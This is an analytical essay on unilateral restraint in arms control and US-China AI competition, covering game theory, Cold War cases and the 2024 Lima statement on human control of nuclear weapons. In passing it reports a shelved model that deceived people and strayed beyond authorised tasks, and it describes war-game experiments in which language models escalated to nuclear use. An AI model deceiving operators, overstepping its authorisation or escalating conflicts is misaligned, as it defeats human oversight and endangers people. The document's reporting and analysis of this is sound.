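Osgood assumed that mistrust was the main obstacle, and that both sides would hold back if each believed the other would. A small example shows when that is true. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or race, and the numbers show how well one of them does.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country restrains | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

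Suppose that if its rival holds back, a country gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help here, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

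Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, and let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. In this game, known as a stag hunt, a convincing first step can change the outcome by making the rival more confident that the other side will hold back. The confidence required rises with the value of racing alone. If that value is 2.5, *p* must be above two-thirds, and if it is 3 or more, no degree of confidence is enough.

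Repeated rounds can make holding back worthwhile even when a country would gain more in a single round by racing alone. A country that races while its rival holds back scores 4 in the first round, but only 1 in the next if the rival retaliates. Its total is 5, compared with 6 if both had held back in both rounds. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the cheating and both sides expect further rounds. It would not work if one round of racing could give a country a permanent lead in AI.

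### Kennedy's test moratorium, 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later called it the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. According to Matthew Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), Kennedy's staff had consulted the Soviets informally beforehand. Moscow also stopped testing, without announcing a halt.

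The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. That was eight weeks after the speech, but the negotiators had years of failed talks to build on. Bunn and Holloway list further steps that followed without treaties: military budget freezes, cuts in the production of bomb material, and the withdrawal of some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies.

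An earlier pause in testing had failed. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958 and Eisenhower joined him that November, but their negotiators could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 after a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy's pause lasted because Khrushchev accepted a narrower ban that still let both sides test underground. Both could keep developing new warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. These terms made the game much closer to the one where racing alone has a payoff of 2.

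Sources disagree about how much Osgood influenced Kennedy. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to *Clinton St. Quarterly*, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT until much later and said Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the thaw stalled that autumn partly because Moscow began to offer steps of its own. Washington then had to match them or sour relations, and it feared losing control of the process.

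### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without making either step conditional on Soviet action. At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. In March 1971 it dropped its objection to a treaty on biological weapons alone, and on 5 August the two governments submitted identical drafts, according to an encyclopedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

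American restraint led the Soviet Union to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviets then secretly expanded their own weapons programme. In the 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders valued a monopoly on these weapons more than mutual restraint, as in the game where racing alone scores 4. Another is that they did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. Nixon's message was also misleading. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that he wanted poorer countries to think germ weapons had little military use, although secret American trials had shown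 that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. Soviet scientists doing similar research were unlikely to believe that message.

The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, whereas the lone restrainer in the example is left with nothing. The convention also had some effect. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that such agreements matter even when states break them, because scientists cannot openly admit to working on the weapons. But for two decades, any president who relied on Soviet restraint would have been badly wrong.

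### The withdrawals of 1991

By September 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and President George H. W. Bush feared that Moscow would lose control of thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. On 27 September he announced that the United States would bring most of its tactical weapons home, dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others. He invited Mikhail Gorbachev to respond but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a larger withdrawal, which American observers expected to involve more than 10,000 weapons.

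Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* explains that these pledges were politically but not legally binding, and that neither side could verify them. Bush did not need the Senate's approval, which a treaty would have required. But the lack of verification later became a problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the United States finished destroying its weapons in 2003, while Russia released little information about its progress. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 had ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so outsiders did not know the size of the original stockpile. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not accounted for several types of weapon.

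Even so, Matthew Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever made. The circumstances were unusually favourable, since Gorbachev had already begun removing weapons from the outlying Soviet republics and both governments had reason to fear what would happen to any left behind. Bush's announcement made it easier for Gorbachev to do quickly, and on a larger scale, what he already partly wanted to do.

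### Restraint in AI by late 2026

Governments have said the most about restraint when discussing autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human input. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, required designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, but did not ban any. Trager counts the directive as unilateral action, but notes that it does nothing to stop the technology from spreading.

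China has no known equivalent. In 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The proposal left states free to develop them, and China defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered little beyond machines that nobody could stop once they were running. Neither government described its position as a response to the other's. Trager reports that after eight years of UN talks the participants had found virtually no common ground, and that in December 2021 they barely managed to schedule ten more days of discussion.

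Companies have given up more definite things. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It had deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The delay was short, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

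The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the new model is still far better at hacking. Because the weights are public, other people can train the missing skill back into the model.

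Moonshot's decision came to light less than four weeks after OpenAI's, but it is very unlikely to have been a reply, because developers must choose their training data well before release. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April is a more plausible influence, though there is no evidence that Moonshot had it in mind. Neither company asked the other country for anything, and neither government is known to have responded. By late 2026, AI developers in both countries had shown restraint, but there was no known case of one country holding back because the other had.

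### Whether slowing down helps China

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a coordinated slowdown in AI development on 12 September 2026. President Trump rejected it the next day, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He objected that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). He also thought that winning would itself help with AI's risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

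The arithmetic supports Trump's position if only American companies slow down. Suppose they lead by eight months and stop for six while Chinese companies continue. Their lead would shrink to two months. It might shrink less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy as they caught up. But it would still shrink, and anyone relying on it for security would be worse off.

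A slowdown that included China would have this effect only if China cheated, which Dodge and Hochberg expect. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. This is a stronger objection to a treaty than to unilateral restraint, which the United States could drop as soon as it had evidence that China was taking advantage. That evidence could still come too late, as it did with biological weapons.

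Trump's argument is also about the overall pace of development, which many possible forms of restraint would barely affect. Moonshot removed some training data and OpenAI held back one model that had failed its tests, but both companies kept competing.

His slogan amounts to a claim that racing alone has a payoff of 4. The executives' call for a coordinated slowdown does little to settle whether he is right, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A better test would be whether a country keeps racing when it is confident that its rival has stopped, but neither country has stopped. The value of winning alone depends on whether a short lead can become permanent and whether the leader can control what it builds. A government gains little by being the first to build a model that deceives its operators. OpenAI evidently thought releasing such a model was worse than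 waiting, although a company also has its customers and reputation to consider.

How much a country gains by racing alone probably depends on the capability. It may gain a lot from designing better weapons, but it gains very little from being the only country to publish a model that any criminal can download and use for hacking, since criminals can use it against that country's own banks.

Even a sincere American step might meet the suspicion that Osgood described. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) that Chinese experts thought the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who refused to stop it shared the aim of containing China. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found that Trump's allies called the executives' warnings overblown or self-serving, and judged major legislation or global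 cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

### Whether a company's restraint counts

A foreign government can learn very little about what a rival country will do from one company's decision. OpenAI does not speak for Washington, and Trump was publicly opposing a slowdown when the company shelved its model, so a Chinese official would have been mistaken to take the delay as a sign of American policy. Other American companies could also carry on regardless.

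Governments can still use company restraint as a model. When a company takes a step voluntarily, as Moonshot did when it published its scores, governments can see that the step is technically possible and roughly how burdensome it is. Washington or Beijing could then adopt the practice for all its companies and invite the other to do the same, which would turn a business decision into the kind of step Osgood had in mind.

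Legislatures can also send and receive signals of restraint. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. The Reagan administration refused to match the offer and tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union continued its own restraint. Bunn and Holloway found that Congress kept the restraint in place in one form or another until 1995. Congress could do the same with AI, but it would need to pass a law, and Garekar describes it as divided and inactive.

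### What makes a step credible

The rival has to be able to see that a country is holding back. The Soviet Union could see this with Kennedy's moratorium but largely could not with Nixon's renunciation. In AI, a change to a downloadable model is unusually easy to see, because American officials can test Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability themselves. They cannot do the same with a closed model that a Chinese company says it has decided not to release. An army's internal rules are even harder to observe.

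To be convincing, a step must also involve giving up something of value. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as economically necessary and militarily insignificant. More recently, the Biden administration pledged not to conduct missile tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris. Scores of countries joined the United States, but by June 2023 Russia and China had not. The United States had already destroyed a satellite in 2008, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington was giving up a test it no longer needed.

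Osgood wanted steps "small and reversible enough that U.S. security would not be endangered", in the Belfer Center's summary, but steps that are easy to reverse give up little, so they may not convince the other side. Bush dealt with this by acting in stages. He first withdrew weapons to American territory, which he could have reversed if Moscow had not responded, and left the irreversible work of dismantling them until later.

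Osgood advised against making specific demands in return for restraint, because a frightened rival would think them excessive. Yet of the nine cases Bunn and Holloway studied, five relied on conditional reciprocity, three resembled GRIT, and one was tit-for-tat. Conditional offers produced most of the successes. However, leaders may have made such offers mainly when they already knew the answer from private talks. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional step of the 1960s.

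GRIT's best result came in December 1988, when Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops without demanding anything in return. The cut was larger than any of these other measures and did more to change how the West saw the Soviet Union. It also exposed him to attack at home, where Soviet generals complained that NATO had not done enough in return. Many hardliners who agreed with them backed the coup against him in August 1991. A leader who specifies a fair exchange is better protected from such critics.

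A country that offers to hold back in return for a concession must ask for something its rival can give up. When President Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a warhead built to kill mainly by radiation, he had to ask for a concession in another field because the Soviets had no such bomb. The Soviets proposed that both sides renounce the bomb, which Washington called inadequate.

American officials would face the same difficulty if they proposed that neither country publish the weights of models above a certain hacking score. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed, so China would give up far more. A fairer first step would be for the United States to withhold public access to closed American models above that score for six months, and ask China to apply the same limit to the weights its companies publish. If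 a Chinese company released such a model anyway, American officials could test it within days and lift their own limit.

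## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States unilaterally promised to keep people in charge of its nuclear decisions. It then asked China to make a similar promise, and China did so in Lima on 16 November 2024. The Lima statement is still the only limit on a military use of AI that both countries have published in the same words. It is very short and does not cover most of what happens inside a nuclear command system.

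### What the two governments published

Biden and Xi signed nothing in Lima, but each government issued its own account of the meeting, with one sentence on nuclear weapons. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the wording is "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the two men "affirmed". The main Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same 13 words, but in it the presidents "stressed" the need. About three and a half hours later, a ministry spokesperson issued a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The three texts differ more in what they add to the nuclear sentence than in its wording.

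| Subject | White House readout | Chinese leaders' readout | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control | Human control |
| AI in the armed forces | Weigh the risks and develop it responsibly | Nothing | Weigh the risks and develop it responsibly |
| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate | Cooperate | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate |

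Beijing evidently had no objection to the sentences on AI risk and military AI, but it left them out of its more formal text.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in any of the three versions. The link to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who told reporters that day that the statement concerned both AI and nuclear doctrine. Under the statement, both countries can put AI into every part of their command systems, as long as a person still decides whether to use the weapons. Some later accounts make the agreement sound much broader than it is. The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

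### How Beijing came to agree

The idea began in Washington with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Kissinger and Allison later took as a model. In January 2021 the commission recommended that the main powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes what followed. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October the Biden administration included similar wording in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy.

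Sullivan proposed in June 2023 that the other nuclear powers do the same. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* lists "a human in the loop" for nuclear command among the measures he hoped to discuss with them, alongside crisis communications and notice of missile tests. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and the Chinese had shown signs of being receptive. But neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout mentioned it.

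The State Department tried again in public in May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks. Paul Dean, an arms control official there, said the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won’t control nuclear weapons*. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reported that he also wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to take up the principle together.

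In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a Seoul summit on the responsible use of AI in the military (REAIM) adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint repeated the American, British and French formula almost word for word. China did not sign, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted at the time. Xi accepted the Lima sentence two months later.

The wording may explain part of the change, since the Seoul text covers everything that informs or carries out a nuclear decision and the Lima text covers only the decision. The setting may also have mattered, because in Seoul China would have been one of dozens of states endorsing a formula written by three nuclear rivals, while in Lima it spoke as the equal of the United States. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside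 and now there was one, and left it to the reporter to "fill in the gaps," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risks, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would separate China from its closest major partner. Sullivan had good reason to stress the difficulty of his own achievement, but the refusal in Seoul and the silence at Woodside support his account. Participants in the expert dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua had agreed on the principle before the presidents did.

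In Lima, Sullivan said he had wanted such a modest rule because the two governments had to begin with basic principles, and human control over nuclear use was "a good place to start". He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to a machine. He also distinguished nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which he said concerned the number of weapons and where countries deploy them. In the wider sense that Schelling and Kissinger gave the term, arms control also includes rules on how rivals may use their weapons.

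### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a country uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and carry it out. The details are secret and differ between countries, but every system has to perform roughly the same six steps.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Within the Lima statement? | Within the 2022 Western promise? |
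|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect a possible launch | Find missiles in sensor data | No | Yes |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine reports and estimate their reliability | No | Yes |
| Advice | Commanders give the leader options | Draft plans and predict the enemy's reply | No | Yes |
| Decision | The leader orders a strike or refuses | Choose in the leader's place | Yes | Yes |
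| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it | Check and route messages | No | Yes |
| Release | Crews launch the weapons | Carry out the launch sequence | Not clearly | Yes |

The Western promise requires a person to remain involved in every "critical" action but does not ban AI from any step. The American version also covers a decision to end nuclear use, which the Lima sentence omits. The difference could matter if a president ordered one strike and then wanted to stop before a second.

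Neither government has said what it means by "human control". The Arms Control Association explains that a person is usually said to be "in the loop" if a weapon cannot select and attack a target without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts on its own but the person can intervene. Chinese or American officials could call either arrangement human control. They could also use the term if a leader had 30 seconds to approve a computer's plan, with no time to ask how the computer had arrived at it.

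A leader might also make the decision long before the attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an American strike killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but chose to leave the final decision to a few duty officers in a bunker. If a future leader switched on an automatic version during a crisis and it then sent launch orders, the government could argue that a human had made the decision by turning it on. The Lima sentence does not clearly exclude this.

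Defining the term would raise other difficulties. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that human control was an important constraint on AI weapons, but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal meaning. China could make the same objection. The United States and China were able to agree on 13 words partly because they did not try to explain them.

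### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when his computers showed an American missile launch, and then four more. The two countries were on bad terms, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

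Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report it. People far above him had the authority to use nuclear weapons, and they might have dismissed the alarm as well. But it was Petrov's judgement that stopped the false alarm, at the second step in the table, and the Lima statement would allow either country to give his job to a machine.

Such a judgement matters because even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms would then be about 100 times as common as true ones, so when the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way would be only about 1 per cent.

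The leader might also have a radar that, like the satellite, detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that wrongly confirms one in every 100 satellite false alarms. If both report missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50 per cent, but only because the radar makes its mistakes independently. If the same AI program interprets both sets of data and misreads them in the same way, the chance is still about 1 per cent, even though the leader sees two confirmations.

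Bad advice can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI adviser has persuaded the leader that the enemy is preparing to strike and that the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000. A single satellite alarm would then make an attack seem about 90 per cent likely. A human would still make the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed, but would base it on a badly mistaken estimate.

The shortage of time makes such errors harder to correct. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and a leader who wants to launch before it lands has only a few minutes to decide after officers have assessed the warning. China traditionally planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, which left much more time. Pentagon analysts have reported for several years that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning. If they are right, warning and assessment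 will matter more in China than they did under the earlier plan.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models give some idea of how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced its next action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents that made some actions more violent than the model had chosen.

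The models played 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them (95 per cent). Full-scale nuclear attacks on the opponent's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, though some temporarily reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to retreat. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a deadline, which is worrying because a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

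Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had earlier run a different experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had one language model control all eight invented countries in a simulated world, and each country chose from 27 actions each day for 14 days. They tested five models from three starting situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and no crisis. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often in sudden jumps. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training was by far the most violent.

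These results are weaker evidence about real armies than the headline figures make them seem. Payne's experiment had only 21 games, and its fixed deadlines and random accidents affected what the models did. A model may also treat a war game as a game, since nobody dies in it and much of the training text about such games ends in escalation. Human players have used nuclear weapons in war games too, and neither experiment tested people on the same scenarios for comparison. The models tested are older than those available in late 2026, which may behave better or worse.

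Both experiments also gave the models the leader's job, the one step that the Lima statement reserves for people, so they support the existing rule more directly than they support a wider one. Applying the results to the advice step means assuming that a model that escalates as a leader would also recommend escalation as an adviser, and that the person receiving the advice would tend to follow it.

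Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people treat advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, while those with a great deal of experience judged it better. A national leader is more likely to know a little about AI than a great deal, and so may also trust it too much. However, generals and presidents differ from ordinary survey respondents, and misidentifying an aircraft in the survey had no consequences.

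### Whether it was new for China

The public commitment was new. In NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR correspondent in Lima reported that China had never made the statement before, and Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made it together. There is no sign that it changed China's practice. China's leaders have always kept tight control over nuclear weapons, and no one has produced evidence that they planned to give any of it up.

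In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" for military AI and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima sentence, but it is vaguer, because a person can be responsible for a launch without having decided on it.

### Whether practice changed, and who could tell

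Congress wrote a related principle into law the month after the Lima meeting. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not weaken three safeguards: the functioning of nuclear weapons, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the provision at length.

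The American law complements the Lima statement. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Section 1638 covers the transmission of the order and the launch. Neither deals directly with warning, assessment or advice. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The section's official title describes it as a "sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress normally uses that phrase for opinions, so the section is weaker than a ban would have been.

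The Lima statement probably did not lead to the law. AGORA records the law's enactment without tracing it to the summit. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted the similarity to Biden and Xi's position, but the House committee released the final text only three weeks after they met. Encode had worked on it with both armed services committees, probably for longer than that. On the American side, the statement confirmed existing policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the executive branch to more than the statement required.

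Nobody outside the Chinese command system can say whether anything changed there. The two presidents arranged no inspections, briefings or exchanges of documents. Inspections would be difficult anyway, because a computer's role in a launch decision depends on software and orders that a government can change overnight. Neither country would show a rival how its leaders send launch orders, since that would help an attacker block them. The two governments could exchange written descriptions of their rules without exposing the equipment, but they have not announced any such exchange.

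### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025, Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command that gave the nuclear powers an opportunity to go further than the Lima statement. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites the statement and urges other countries to make similar declarations. It also demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons. These states would also voluntarily inform international forums of how they carry out those policies.

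The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine, so they abstained.

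The United States voted against a text that cited its own agreement with China approvingly, and China declined to support the text. The United States still supported human control. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of the United States and Britain, the three countries repeated their 2022 promise and complained that the resolution gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. American diplomats objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI, which they said might lead to "a global governance regime". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar text the year before, when Biden was president.

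Some governments without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not consider what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up work should proceed. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, who had then "elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026 as well.

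The votes suggest that the nuclear powers will say humans are in control but will resist other countries' efforts to specify how. China's abstention fits what it did in Seoul. Both times it declined to endorse a text covering the wider command system, and between the two it accepted the narrower rule.

### The change of president

Biden had nine weeks left in office when he met Xi. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, and he answered, "No, obviously not." Sullivan later told The Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

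The United States nevertheless kept its commitment under Trump, whose diplomats repeated it at the United Nations in October 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, his administration told members of the Nonproliferation Treaty in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is the same policy Biden adopted in 2022, and it still covers advice to the president, transmission of his orders and release of the weapons.

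Neither government repeated the sentence on nuclear weapons in the lists it published after the September 2026 summit, and the broader understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November does not appear in the Chinese account. Both countries still hold the position they took in Lima, but they hold it separately, and no official of either government has publicly described the sentence as an obligation to the other.

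### What came after it

Sullivan hoped in 2024 that the statement would be a foundation for further work on both AI safety and nuclear risk, but little followed for well over a year. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement human control.

The military-AI summits also lost support. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the final document, which RSIS (2026) notes had not happened before. China had endorsed the first text, from The Hague in 2023, and the United States had endorsed both that text and Seoul's. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 countries in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), compared with more than 60 for the Seoul blueprint. Dawn's *US, China opt out of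 joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) attributes some of the hesitation to tension between the United States and its European allies, which was unrelated to the Lima statement.

The principle itself has spread more successfully. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, Pakistan has endorsed the idea, and Russia has written that human judgement plays the decisive role in its nuclear affairs. Counting Britain, France, the United States and China, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made statements of this kind. The Lima statement may have encouraged some of them, although the three Western powers had set the example earlier.

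### A valuable first rule, or a ban on nothing

The Lima statement is easy to criticize. The two governments renounced something neither intended to do, didn't define their terms, and included no means of verification. Sullivan came close to conceding the first point when he said that he saw no imminent risk. If China gave up nothing by making the promise, the promise is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

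Sullivan replies that the negotiation was hard even though the principle was obvious. He described the 2024 statement to The Times as "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two governments could agree on anything about AI. People in the AI industry seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Two industry sources told the newspaper in May 2026 that insiders were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on particular risks, with the nuclear pact as an example, rather than one sweeping agreement.

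Arms control can also be worthwhile when it bans something nobody yet wants. When the superpowers signed the seabed treaty in 1971, neither had any nuclear weapons there. Such a ban becomes useful if a country is later tempted to do what it prohibits, as could happen with the 2024 statement. A leader who feared a sudden strike on the capital, with only minutes to respond, might decide that automatic retaliation was the safest way to deter one. Generals who proposed it would then have to justify breaking their own president's public promise.

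That benefit depends on the promise being clear enough for a violation to be recognized. The seabed treaty defines which weapons are forbidden and where, and lets each party observe the other's activities. The Lima statement would probably stop a government from openly announcing that a machine could order a nuclear attack. It would do much less to stop a government from giving machines a growing share of the work while a person still gave the final order. Militaries are more likely to adopt AI gradually than to hand over the decision in one step, so the statement hardly addresses the most probable danger. It was worth having as a beginning, but its critics are right that it restrained very little by itself.

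### What a stronger text would contain

The most useful addition to the statement would be a definition of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could agree that an authorised person must approve each use at the time, after receiving the warning and the assessment, and that no leader may give this approval in advance to an automatic system. This would close the gap that Perimeter illustrates and leave both countries free to plan for a human successor if an attack killed the leader.

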